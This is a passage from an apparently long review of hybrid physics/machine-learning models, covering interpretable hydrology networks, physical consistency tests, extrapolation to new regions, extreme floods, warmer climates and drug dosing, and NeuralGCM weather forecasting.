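A formula can also be wrong even when the network fits perfectly. In the earlier example of a declining quantity whose rate of change is −0.5x − 0.1x², a hybrid whose known term is −2x learns the remainder, 1.5x − 0.1x². Symbolic regression would recover this remainder exactly, and a reader would take 1.5x for a growth process that doesn't exist. In the earlier cases, symbolic regression worked for Rackauckas and colleagues' predator-prey system but gave nonsense for Vafa and colleagues' transformer.

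### A network made of readable parts

Hydrologists have also tried building networks from units that are readable before training starts. Wang and Gupta (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron*, describe such a unit, the mass-conserving perceptron or MCP. It is a single water store X, updated every day:

X(tomorrow) = X + rain − G_out·X − G_loss·X

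G_out is the fraction of the stored water that flows to the river, and G_loss is the fraction that evaporates. These two fractions and the fraction that stays in the store add up to one. In the basic unit, both are S-shaped curves. G_out depends only on the amount of stored water, and G_loss depends only on how much water the air could take up. After training sets the unit's seven parameters, a hydrologist can plot both curves. An optional extra gate exchanges water with the surroundings in either direction, so the unit can represent an unmeasured spring, which the MC-LSTM's sink cannot represent.

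In *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations*, Wang and Gupta (2024) joined several units into networks and tested them on 40 years of data from the Leaf River in Mississippi. In a network of three units, one released water slowly all year and supplied about 12% of the flow. The other two responded to rain and supplied about 44% each. Wang and Gupta loosely interpret the three as groundwater, shallow underground flow and surface flow.

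Each unit receives all of the rain, and the predicted flow is a weighted average of the units' outputs, so each unit models the whole basin rather than one layer of it. With five units, two of the release curves were nearly identical, and Wang and Gupta found that several interpretations were possible.

They then trained networks separately on each of 513 US basins and scored the networks by a rescaled Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability. Scores of 0 and 1 mean the same as for the NSE.

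| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| One MCP unit | 0.72 |
| Three units | 0.78 |
| Five units, each gate using the contents of all five stores | 0.81 |
| The same, without a limit on evaporation | 0.86 |
| LSTM with five memory cells | 0.89 |

The more accurate versions are harder to interpret. A gate that depends on five stores can't be plotted as a single curve, and without the evaporation limit, a store can lose more water than the air could take up. Removing the limit helped most in the mountains of the western United States, and Wang and Gupta suggest that the extra losses make up for the lack of a snow store. Training on single basins is an unusual handicap for an LSTM, so 0.89 is not the best LSTMs can do.

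The gap closed once the networks included units designed for snow. In *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026), the best MCP models and the best single-basin LSTMs both had a median score of 0.90. The MCP models used 69 parameters on average, and the LSTMs used 116.

In the new study, Wang and Gupta are more cautious about what the stores mean. Training on river flow can change what a unit does, so a store designed for snow may not represent snow after training. They also arranged the units in two ways, as a conventional water model with fixed routes and as a freer network. The structures selected under the two arrangements matched in detail in only 34% of basins, but had the same number of stores in about 75%. Flow data are therefore better for determining how many stores a basin needs than what each store represents.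 To identify what the stores represent, Wang and Gupta recommend also training and testing against measurements of snow, soil moisture and groundwater.

### Models that can be caught out

Internal quantities are useful even when their meaning is uncertain, because they can reveal errors that don't show in the flow. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same flow record. One conserved water, and the other lost 15% of its water to an unreported sink. Their NSEs were 0.97 and 0.93, both above the 0.75 threshold for "very good" in a widely used guideline.

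HydroTuring, released in November 2026, is a set of 37 physical tests for river models: 24 of mass, seven of energy and six of momentum. Each test generates artificial weather, runs the model and compares its outputs with a physical limit. About half the tests run the model at least twice and change one thing between runs, such as the temperature or storm size. Li and colleagues checked the tests on 18 models that obey the relevant law exactly and 59 that they had deliberately broken.

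One of the models tested was a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM, which predicts only river flow. It could not be scored on 26 of the 37 tests, in 24 cases because the test needed values for evaporation, storage or heat. It passed five of the other 11 and failed six. It correctly showed no response to a storm before it arrived, and it predicted more flow from a wet basin than from a dry one. But when the largest storm was scaled up, only 35 of the 526 millimetres of added rain reached the river in the model's predictions, although the soil could hold no more than 320 millimetres. During two years without rain, the predicted flow stayed at about 0.3 millimetres per day instead of falling towards zero.

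A model that reports more quantities can fail more checks. The mechanistic model HYPE put 363 millimetres of water into soil with room for 320. Another, SHUD, evaporated 1.27 times as much water as the air could take up. A third, XAJ, balanced its water to within 2.5% over the whole record but failed to balance it in 133 of 1,316 rain events. The LSTM may imply errors just as large, but nobody could find them because it reports no soil or evaporation figures.

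More of the tests could be applied to the hybrids, but they also failed some. Li and colleagues tested five versions of an MCP network, saved at different stages of training. All five balanced their water to within 0.001% of the rain, as their construction guarantees, but each failed other tests, from two for an early version to six for a much later one. When a storm doubled in size, the later version's flow rose by 1.17 times the added rain. A version of HBV with learned parameters also passed the water-balance tests that applied to it. But when snow fell as rain instead, its total flow changed by 35% of the rain, exceeding the 5% limit.

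Overall, models based on machine learning passed 74% of the tests on which they could be scored, and mechanistic models passed 76%. A missing output doesn't count as a failure, so these percentages favour models with few outputs. Nearly half (49%) of all combinations of model and test could not be scored. Mechanistic models had missing outputs too, and few included heat flows.

The tests use an invented basin, so a trained network may fail because the conditions are unfamiliar rather than because it has learned bad physics. Results also depend on how the tester translates the basin into the model's inputs. For the HBV hybrid, one reasonable choice about a seasonal attribute changed two results. Li and colleagues also note that the tests check whether reported quantities are consistent, not whether they are real. One of their deliberately broken models sets its storage to whatever value closes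 the water balance. This model passes the balance check, and the tests detect the fault only because the storage goes outside its physical range. The Nonsense hybrid's stores could pass the balance check too, since that model also conserves water.

### Reading the memory of a pure network

A pure network also has internal quantities, but nobody has named them. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) looked for familiar quantities in small LSTMs with ten memory cells. They trained the LSTMs separately on a snowy US basin and a snow-free one.

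They first measured how far back the weather affected each day's prediction, using integrated gradients. This method moves the inputs gradually from a baseline, here all zeros, to their actual values x, and gives each input the credit

credit = (x − baseline) × (average slope of the output along the way)

In the snowy basin, only the last 10 to 20 days mattered in summer, but during the spring melt the last 140 to 150 days mattered, back to the start of winter. The LSTM had therefore learned, without an equation for snow, that winter precipitation affects the river months later.

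Kratzert and colleagues then compared the memory cells with the snow and soil stores of the Sacramento model and its companion snow model. Several cells correlated strongly with these stores. The cell that best matched the snow store, which they call a "snow-cell", grew when precipitation fell at temperatures near or below freezing and shrank with sunshine, as snow does.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The reference values came from another model, not from measurements. Some high correlations are likely when ten cells are compared with several stores, because many quantities in a river basin follow the seasons. A cell's value also has no physical units, so nobody can check whether it satisfies a water balance.

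A trained probe can express a network's internal state in physical units, as Lees and colleagues showed for soil moisture. Their probe tracked soil moisture slightly better than the SHM hybrid's soil store did, but a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the network's predictions. A hybrid's soil store directly affects the predicted flow, unless the learned part bypasses it.

Naming a cell or a store also relies on existing theory. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, a conference abstract in the philosophy of science, uses the term "semantic opacity" for the problem that translating a model's output into scientific concepts may require assumptions about the subject the model is meant to help explain. Kratzert and colleagues could recognise a snow cell because hydrologists already had a model of snow, but they could not have identified a cell that tracked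 an unknown process in the same way.

### Does understanding require a readable model?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two types of people live on a grid and move to the nearest empty space if more than 70% of their neighbours are of the other type. The grid ends up segregated. Anyone can follow these rules, but alone they show only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, a researcher also needs evidence that such preferences drive people's moves there.

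Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than a model's opacity does. On this view, scientists could learn about a phenomenon from a network they cannot read, if enough outside evidence connected the network to the phenomenon. The argument also explains why a hybrid needs more than readable equations. The Nonsense model is as easy to read as Schelling's, but hydrologists have good evidence that rivers don't work the way it describes.

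Some philosophers accept this for weak kinds of understanding but reject it for explanations. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects instead that the main problem is mechanism uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the causes behind the patterns that machine-learning models find. The models' link to the world is less of a problem because they are already grounded in data. This seems a better description of the river LSTMs. They predict real flows in hundreds of basins, so few hydrologists doubt that they have found real patterns, but the predictions alone do not show which processes are responsible. The Monod formula has the same limitation, since it summarises how microbes grow but does not explain why.

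How much understanding is enough may also depend on what could go wrong. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works. A hybrid that is good enough for planning a bioreactor experiment might therefore not be good enough for choosing a patient's dose.

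In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh (2021) defends the value of representing processes. Most clouds are too small for a global climate model's grid, so modellers traditionally add simplified formulas for their effects. Some researchers have replaced these formulas with networks trained on detailed cloud simulations, which makes the climate model a hybrid. Kawamleh argues that such a network only reproduces the relation between the simulation's inputs and outputs, and does not represent cloud processes even indirectly.

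Her best argument is that a network is harder to test than a traditional formula. One such formula assumed that tall clouds form only when the atmosphere is unstable. Observations published in 1979 found less of this cloud activity where instability was greater, so scientists lost confidence in models that relied on the assumption. A network has no stated assumption that observations could undermine in this way. Scientists can mainly check how well it fits, and a good fit is weak evidence because the network was trained to fit.

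Kawamleh also blames the missing processes for the networks' failures in unfamiliar climates. In one study from 2018, the hybrid worked with sea surfaces 3 degrees warmer than in training but not 4 degrees, and three other studies also reported failures. This part of the argument is weaker because the narrow range of the training data could instead explain the failures. The studies also date from 2018 to 2020, so they are weak evidence about current hybrids.

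Some newer work keeps the equations for clouds. According to Slashdot's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines*, a summary of a 2026 magazine article, Tapio Schneider's group at Caltech has built a climate model, CLIMA, in which machine learning adjusts the cloud parameters inside traditional physics equations. Its assumptions about clouds are still explicit, so researchers can test them against observations. But as the river hybrids showed, keeping the equations doesn't establish whether they contribute more to the model's predictions than the adjusted parameters do.

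## Do hybrids predict better in new places, in extreme floods and under new treatments?

Hybrids often predict better than data-driven models when conditions differ greatly from the training data, but the advantage is usually modest and can disappear if the mechanism leaves out an important process. In hydrology, the advantage is clearest for whole regions without river gauges. For extreme floods, one team found no reliable difference between a hybrid and an LSTM, while another found that a newer hybrid did better. In simulated tests of drug dosing, a hybrid did best for patients unlike those in the training data.

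### Why a mechanism might extrapolate

The argument for hybrids is that laws of nature also hold where nobody has taken measurements. Conservation of mass, for example, applies to water in a basin without a gauge and in a storm larger than any on record. A data-driven model has to infer what happens there from other basins or smaller storms, whereas a mechanistic model can use the same equations everywhere.

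In a hybrid, however, only part of the model has this advantage. If an LSTM sets the parameters of a water model, the water model's equations still apply in a new place, but the LSTM receives the same unfamiliar inputs as a purely data-driven model would. Suppose a store holds S = 100 millimetres of water and releases Q = S/k per day. If an LSTM trained on gently sloping basins sets k to 20 days in a steep basin where 2 days would be right, the model predicts a flow of 5 millimetres per day instead of 50. The water balance keeps the rest of the water in the model, so it can reach the river later, but by then the flood has passed. The LSTM may also have learned to bypass some of the stores, as the entropy study found in one British basin, so that less of the mechanism is available for predictions in new places.

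An LSTM trained on hundreds of basins may also have to extrapolate less than it seems. A storm that would break the record in one basin may be ordinary in another, and a cool basin that warms by a few degrees may come to resemble a warm basin in the training data. Researchers therefore have to test whether hybrids extrapolate better.

### Basins and regions without gauges

Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, compared a hybrid with an LSTM in US basins that neither had seen. The hybrid runs 16 copies of the conceptual model HBV side by side and averages their flows. An LSTM sets the parameters, two of which can change daily. One of these, β, controls how much rain and meltwater passes through the soil towards the river:

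share passed on = (water in soil / soil capacity)^β

Half-full soil passes on half the water when β = 1 and an eighth when β = 3. The equation caps this share at one, so the LSTM can't create water by changing β.

In the easier test, Feng and colleagues split the basins into ten random groups and predicted each group with models trained on the other nine. Most test basins therefore had neighbours in the training data. In the harder test, they divided the country into seven regions and predicted each region from the other six. The training and test data came from the same decade, so only the location was new. The median NSEs over 531 basins were:

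| Basins left out of training | Weather data | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random groups | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Whole regions | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Whole regions | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Leaving out whole regions instead of random groups lowered the LSTM's score by 0.10 or 0.11 and the hybrid's by 0.05 to 0.07. The choice of weather data also affected the scores. Feng and colleagues suspect that the Maurer rainfall data are more biased, which would hurt the hybrid more because it conserves water, so it cannot correct the rainfall totals.

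The difference was larger for trends over the decade. With random groups of basins left out, both models predicted the trend in each basin's average flow well, with an R² of 0.87 for the LSTM and about 0.88 for the hybrid. With whole regions left out, the LSTM's R² fell to 0.64 and the hybrid's stayed at 0.88. For trends in high flows, the LSTM's R² fell from 0.76 to 0.27 and the hybrid's stayed at about 0.77. Neither model predicted trends in low flows well, even with random groups. Feng and colleagues suspect this is partly because HBV's groundwater store is too simple to represent slow changes.

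They attribute the hybrid's advantage to the fact that a basin's attributes can affect the predicted flow only through the HBV parameters that the LSTM sets, whereas in a plain LSTM the attributes can affect every step of the calculation. The maps of β support this explanation, because the broad pattern across the country changed little when each region's β came from a network trained on the other six regions. Letting two parameters vary daily also improved the hybrid's scores in new regions, although Feng and colleagues had expected the extra flexibility to cause overfitting.

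Their other check on the mechanism, which compared the hybrid's evaporation with satellite estimates, is weaker. The median correlation was about 0.84, even in regions left out of training. But evaporation follows the seasons closely, so a model with the wrong structure might also score well, as the Nonsense hybrid did for soil moisture.

The comparison may slightly understate what LSTMs can do, because averaging several networks usually improves predictions and Feng and colleagues did not do this. Two of the four researchers declared a financial interest in a company that could benefit from the results.

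### Across continents

Feng, Beck and colleagues, in *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, extended the comparison to 3,753 basins around the world. They report these median Kling–Gupta efficiencies, for which 1 is again a perfect score:

| Test | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Same basins, different years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random groups of basins left out | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Europe left out | 0.52 | 0.58 |
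| South America left out | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The LSTM did better than the hybrid when the training data included the test basins or their neighbours, but worse on a new continent. Neither model predicted well in South America, where some of the flow records also look wrong. The hybrid's score of 0.31 there came from a version with constant parameters. A version with parameters that changed daily scored lower, probably because it overfitted, although the same flexibility had helped in the United States.

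The global data also showed that HBV's structure is inadequate in polar and cold basins. When the models were tested on their training basins in different years, the hybrid had a median score of 0.62 in polar basins, compared with the LSTM's 0.81. In cold basins the scores were 0.71 and 0.78. HBV has no equations for glaciers or frozen soil. Gauges also tend to miss some of the snow, which hurts the hybrid more than the LSTM.

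Both models did badly in arid basins, and the hybrid did worse. Many arid rivers dry up, but HBV's slowest store releases water in proportion to what it holds, so its flow shrinks without reaching zero. HBV also leaves out dams and irrigation, which strongly affect rivers in many dry regions. The hybrid's advantage on a new continent therefore probably depends on whether HBV includes the processes that matter there.

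### Floods larger than any in the training data

In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained models on ordinary years and tested them on years with large floods. The models were an average of five LSTMs, HBV calibrated separately for each basin, and the same kind of hybrid that Feng and colleagues used.

For each of 531 US basins, they first estimated the 5-year flood, which is the daily flow that a river has a one-in-five chance of exceeding in any given year. They trained the models on years that stayed below this flow and tested them on years that exceeded it. Because the LSTM uses a full year of weather for each prediction, they left 365 days between training and test periods to stop test data from leaking into training. This gave 9,489 years of training data and 3,429 years of test data.

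The median NSE over the whole test period was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. These scores include many ordinary days, so the researchers also measured the percentage error at 17,580 flood peaks. The LSTM was slightly more accurate for peaks up to the 25-year flood. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors, and above the 100-year level HBV was about as accurate as either. None of the models predicted floods above the 50-year level well, with errors close to 60%.

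Small differences between networks can come from their random starting weights, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starts. For floods above the 25-year level, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven cases and the LSTM in three, and they tied in four. The differences were smaller than the variation between random starts, so they are not evidence that either model is better.

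The models had similar average scores, but their performance differed between regions. The LSTM did better in the dry centre of the country, where intense storms can send water straight over the surface into rivers. HBV cannot represent this direct flow because it passes all water through stores that smooth out the peak. The hybrid did better for the rarest floods in the wet Pacific Northwest, because the LSTM could not predict flows as high as some of those floods.

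### Why an LSTM has a maximum flow

An LSTM of the usual design calculates flow as a weighted sum of its hidden states:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Each hidden state h lies between −1 and 1, so the predicted flow cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, however much rain falls. For the LSTMs trained without large floods, this limit was 83.9 millimetres per day, and the highest flow they predicted was 78.9. In the Pacific Northwest, seven of the ten basins with the largest errors had floods above the limit.

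HBV's stores have no upper limit, and its equations must account for all the rain, so neither HBV nor the hybrid has such a ceiling. The hybrid still underestimated the largest floods, partly because β reached the end of its permitted range, so the LSTM could not adjust it further. In two Oregon basins, the river also carried more water during the flood than the recorded rainfall supplied, perhaps because the rainfall data were too low or because melting snow, which HBV failed to simulate, added water.

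Leaving large floods out of the training data lowers the LSTM's ceiling, so this test exaggerates the problem. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, avoided this by training on all the floods in ten years of data from 196 Swiss basins. The ceiling was still only 73 millimetres per day, although the training data included a flood of 183 millimetres per day. Only 66 days, about 0.01% of the data, exceeded the ceiling, so the LSTM could fit the data well overall without matching those days.

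Baste and colleagues then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with the kind of storm that engineers plan for, such as a 50-year or 300-year storm. In the three basins with the strongest response, a 300-year storm brought 39% more rain in a day than a 50-year storm. The LSTM's peak flow rose by 6%, while the hybrid's rose by 51%. The LSTM never predicted a flow above 60 millimetres per day, even with 1,000 millimetres of rain per day for several days. The models differed much less for storms that lasted three or five days, and in basins where little of the rain reached the river.

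Hydrologists expect flow to rise at least in proportion to rain in such storms, because soaked soil can absorb little more. The LSTM did the opposite, partly because its gates blocked the extra rain from entering its memory. Larger networks and more data helped somewhat, but an LSTM with four times as many hidden states, trained on Swiss and US basins together, still reached only 110 millimetres per day, far below the largest floods in its training data.

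The LSTM inside the hybrid also stopped responding to extra rain. In a plain LSTM this limits the predicted flow, but in the hybrid it only stops the parameters from changing. Here the equations reduce the harm from unfamiliar inputs, because extra rain still passes through HBV's stores, whose outflow rises in proportion to the water they hold.

This is good evidence that the hybrid responds more plausibly, but it doesn't show that its flood predictions are accurate, because nobody has observed how the rivers respond to these invented storms. A proportional response is a simplification, since flow can rise faster than rain when the soil is soaked. The LSTM did better on real data, with a median NSE of 0.84 compared with 0.79 for the hybrid.

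### A newer hybrid that did better

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events*, found a clearer advantage for hybrids. They tested two versions of the HBV hybrid on floods outside the range of the training data. The newer version predicted floods at or above the 5-year level better than an LSTM did, and its advantage grew for rarer floods. At or above the 50-year level, its median NSE was 0.06 higher, and its peak errors were smaller in 80% of events.

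Acuña Espinoza and colleagues may have found no such advantage because they used the older hybrid. Song and colleagues report that letting more parameters vary daily improved predictions of extremes. The choice of loss function also affected the newer hybrid more than it affected the LSTM, so training with an unsuitable loss could understate how well a hybrid can predict.

The same research group developed the hybrid and ran this test, and several of the researchers behind the less favourable result had helped establish LSTMs in hydrology. An independent comparison that tunes both models equally well would be more convincing. The hybrid's structure may also improve. In a conference abstract, *Improving Operational Extreme Flood Forecasting and Climate Change Impact Assessment*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, stress the importance of including nonlinear ways in which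 floods form, which a simple chain of proportional stores leaves out.

### Rivers in a warmer climate

Nobody can yet check predictions for a future climate against measurements, but some are implausible. If temperature rises and rainfall stays the same, more water should evaporate and less should reach the river, at least in basins without glaciers. Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, found that an LSTM trained on 15 basins sometimes predicted more flow under warming, while one trained on over 500 basins gave more realistic results.

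Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested whether such models predict the right amount of drying. They trained models on basins around the Great Lakes, then raised the temperature by 4 °C and left rain and sunlight unchanged.

The test depends on potential evaporation, the amount of water that the air could take up if enough were available. One formula estimates it almost entirely from temperature, and another also uses incoming radiation. Both work well for the past, because warm periods usually have more sunlight. But with 4 °C of warming and no extra sunlight, the temperature formula gives about 16% more potential evaporation, which is too much. A model that has learned how evaporation works should therefore predict less drying with the radiation-based estimates than with the temperature-based ones.

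Three conceptual models did so, with a median loss of flow of 17–25% using the temperature formula and 6–9% using the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a loss of about 20% with either formula. It had apparently learned that high temperatures go with low flow, but not that much of this effect comes from sunlight. Its accuracy on past data did not reveal this problem. In basins and years left out of training, its median NSE was 0.68, compared with at most 0.50 for the conceptual models, which had to use parameters from nearby basins.

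Training on more varied basins did not solve the problem. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States, many of them much warmer than the Great Lakes, predicted a loss of about 25%. Warmer places usually get more sunlight too, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a cool place warms without extra sunlight.

The MC-LSTM conserves water, but it was also fairly insensitive to the choice of formula. Wi and Steinschneider therefore built a version that ties the water entering its unobserved sink to potential evaporation. This version predicted much less drying with the energy formula, as the conceptual models did. Its NSE in new basins and years was 0.66, close to the LSTM's.

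The modified network's sink also matched satellite-based estimates of evaporation about as well as the best conceptual models did, and much better than the original MC-LSTM did. However, some of this agreement arises because the satellite-based estimates use the same energy formula that was used to calculate the model's potential evaporation.

Another test showed that unfamiliar inputs can undermine a network that obeys a conservation law. Wi and Steinschneider also updated each basin's supposedly fixed attributes, such as average temperature and dryness, to match the warmer climate. All three kinds of network then predicted more river flow in 15–40% of basins, although rainfall had not increased. The MC-LSTM could do this without breaking the water balance by sending less water to its sink.

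The conceptual models are an imperfect standard. They disagreed about whether warming would raise or lower the lowest flows, and their agreement on average flow could reflect shared assumptions. But the LSTM also barely responded to a change in potential evaporation that should affect the flow, which is further evidence against it.

### Why treatments are harder than forecasts

Raising the temperature without changing the sunlight is an intervention, which sets one factor independently of others that normally vary with it. Choosing a drug dose poses the same problem. Suppose the peak level of a drug equals the dose divided by body weight, and doctors always give 2 milligrams per kilogram. A 60-kilogram patient receives 120 milligrams, a 90-kilogram patient receives 180, and both reach a level of 2.

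A network trained on these records can predict every patient's level perfectly by always outputting 2. If a doctor then gives the 60-kilogram patient 180 milligrams, the network still predicts 2, but the true level is 3. More records of the same kind would not help, because dose and weight never vary separately in them. A model with the equation level = dose/weight would correctly predict 3.

Doctors may also choose doses for reasons missing from the records, for example by giving less to patients who look frail. A model could then attribute the effect of frailty to the dose, a problem called confounding. A hybrid can have the same problem if its learned part is flexible enough.

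Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, designed a hybrid for such questions. If X is the state of the patient and u(t) is the treatment at time t, then

dX/dt = f_known(X) + f_learned(X) + [g_known(X) + g_learned(X)]·u(t)

The two f terms describe what happens without treatment, and the two g terms describe the effect of each unit of treatment. Doubling the treatment therefore doubles its immediate effect on the rate of change, whereas a network that received X and u together could learn any relation between them. If the effect really is proportional to the dose, the model can predict the effects of doses outside the training range.

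Meir and colleagues fix the mechanistic parameters before training the corrections, to stop the learned terms from replacing the mechanism. When the parameters are unknown, another network learns to estimate them from simulated examples. This keeps the mechanism in use but does not show that its parameters are right, and they warn against reading the estimates as the true values.

### A pendulum and an anaesthetic

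The first test used 5,000 simulated rods swinging under a constant twisting force of 10 to 12 units. The hybrid's known equation described a pendulum with all its mass at one point. With forces in the same range, the hybrid had slightly smaller errors than a neural ODE (a differential equation made entirely of networks). With forces of 12.5 to 13.5, both lost accuracy, but the hybrid lost less. The point-mass equation alone had the largest errors.

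This test was easier for the hybrid than it sounds. If θ is the angle, ω the speed of rotation and τ the twisting force, the rod and the point mass both obey

dω/dt = −a·sin θ + b·τ

where a and b are constants for each pendulum. A point mass with a suitable length and mass would therefore move exactly like the rod. The equation had the right form all along, and its errors came from the estimated parameters.

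The second test was about propofol, a common anaesthetic. The mechanistic part tracks the drug in the blood, muscle and fat. The level at the site where the drug acts, Cₑ, follows the blood level, Cₚ, with a delay:

dCₑ/dt = k·(Cₚ − Cₑ)

Thomas Schnider and colleagues estimated the parameters in 1998 from 24 healthy adults, and the resulting model is known to be inaccurate for very heavy patients. Meir and colleagues used a newer model, based on about 1,000 people, to simulate the "true" drug levels. They took the age, sex, weight and height of 12,155 real patients from hospital records, along with whether each had received opioids.

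The training data left out everyone over 60 and everyone with a body mass index above 30. Each model then chose a total dose for every test patient, to be given as injections of 30 milligrams every ten seconds. The candidate doses ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 milligrams per kilogram for patients under 55 and from 1 to 1.5 for older patients. Meir and colleagues measured how far each choice was from the best dose according to the simulator, and repeated the training and testing 20 times:

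| Test patients | Smallest average error | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | neural ODE | mechanistic model |
| Over 60 or with a high body mass index | hybrid | mechanistic model |
| Over 60 and with a high body mass index | hybrid | neural ODE |

The results fit the case for hybrids, since the purely data-driven model did best on familiar patients and the hybrid did best on unfamiliar ones. However, Schnider and colleagues studied 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so the mechanistic model already contained some information about people over 60. Part of the hybrid's advantage may therefore come from extra data rather than from laws that extrapolate.

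The simulator also divides the body into the same compartments as the hybrid, which makes the hybrid's equations more accurate than they would be for real patients. In the mechanistic part, each milligram injected adds a milligram to the blood, but the learned corrections can break this balance.

Meir and colleagues advise using hybrids when prior knowledge is relevant but incomplete. If the equations are very poor, a purely data-driven model may do better, and if they are already accurate, a learned correction may only add noise. Their method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, and that doctors fix the dosing schedule in advance. During real operations, anaesthetists watch the patient and adjust the dose, so training on ordinary hospital records would break the second assumption and could easily break the first.

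## Do hybrids hold up in record weather and a warmer climate?

Hybrids can forecast ordinary weather about as well as the best physical and purely learned models, but there is much less evidence about how they handle record-breaking weather. In a 2026 study, a physical model beat learned models on record heat, cold and wind, but the study included no hybrids. Newer learned models have since done better than a physical model on record temperatures. NeuralGCM, the best-known hybrid, becomes unreliable in a climate much warmer than today's.

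### Three ways to make a forecast

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. It uses equations for motion, mass and heat to calculate how these values change over short time steps. Clouds and turbulence are smaller than the boxes, so the model approximates their effects with tuned formulas. The leading model of this kind is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its boxes are about 9 kilometres wide.

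A purely learned model has no such equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. Repeating this 40 times, with each prediction as the next input, gives a ten-day forecast. GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physical model. Most learned models also start each forecast from a state estimated with a physical model, so they still depend on physics indirectly.

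Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, describe the hybrid, NeuralGCM. If x is the state of the atmosphere, then

dx/dt = f_solver(x) + f_network(x in one column of air)

The solver calculates the large-scale flow of the atmosphere. The network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. For each vertical column of air, the same network takes the conditions as input and outputs adjustments to their rates of change.

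The developers trained the network inside the solver. They started the whole model from an ERA5 state, compared its forecast with later ERA5 data, and passed the gradients back through the solver to the network's weights. The training forecasts lengthened from six hours to five days, so the network also learned to cope with the effects of its own errors. Earlier hybrids often became unstable because their networks were trained separately on cloud simulations and connected to the solver only afterwards.

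### NeuralGCM's record so far

*Dmitrii Kochkov* (Thompson, 2026), a profile of NeuralGCM's lead developer, reports that the model forecasts weather up to 15 days ahead as well as the best models and reproduces past temperature patterns at least as accurately as leading climate models. Even its finest version uses grid boxes about 80 kilometres wide, much larger than those in HRES.

Kochkov and colleagues expected NeuralGCM to cope better with unfamiliar weather than a purely learned model such as GraphCast, because NeuralGCM's network works on one column of the atmosphere at a time. They trained both models on data up to 2017 and tested them on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test moved further from the training period, and NeuralGCM's did not. This favours the hybrid, but the climate changes only a little in five years.

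A climate simulation has to run for decades without its errors building up. NeuralGCM completed 35 of 37 two-year simulations. A coarser version completed only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations, and the rest became unstable. The 22 that finished reproduced the rise in global temperature since 1980, but the model received the observed sea surface temperatures, which already contain much of the warming.

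Kochkov and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM with seas warmer than they have been. With 1 or 2 °C of extra warming, the model showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect. With 4 °C it did not, and the simulated climate drifted in the runs with warmer seas. They conclude that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. One of the older hybrids that Kawamleh discusses also failed at 4 °C. The solver's equations still hold in a warmer world, but the network has to predict the effects of clouds in air hotter and moister than any it has learned from.

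Rainfall was another weakness of the first version of NeuralGCM, which predicted only the difference between precipitation and evaporation. Janni Yuval and colleagues later trained a version directly on satellite measurements of rain, because ERA5's rainfall contains errors from its physical model. This version predicted rain more accurately than ECMWF's physical ensemble in the medium range, and simulated heavy rain and the daily timing of rain more realistically than conventional climate models. But its grid boxes are about 300 kilometres wide, so it can't show which towns a cloudburst will flood.

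In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival. The forecasts combined NeuralGCM, ECMWF's learned model and historical rainfall data.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models can forecast weather beyond the range of their training data. They counted a record wherever the temperature or wind at a place on land in 2018 or 2020 went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is far smaller, because one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring grid points.

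One study compared HRES with three purely learned models: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which was developed in Shanghai. The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on records at almost every lead time, especially a few days ahead. The learned models underestimated temperatures for heat records and overestimated them for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the record was broken, as if the previous record loosely limited their forecasts.

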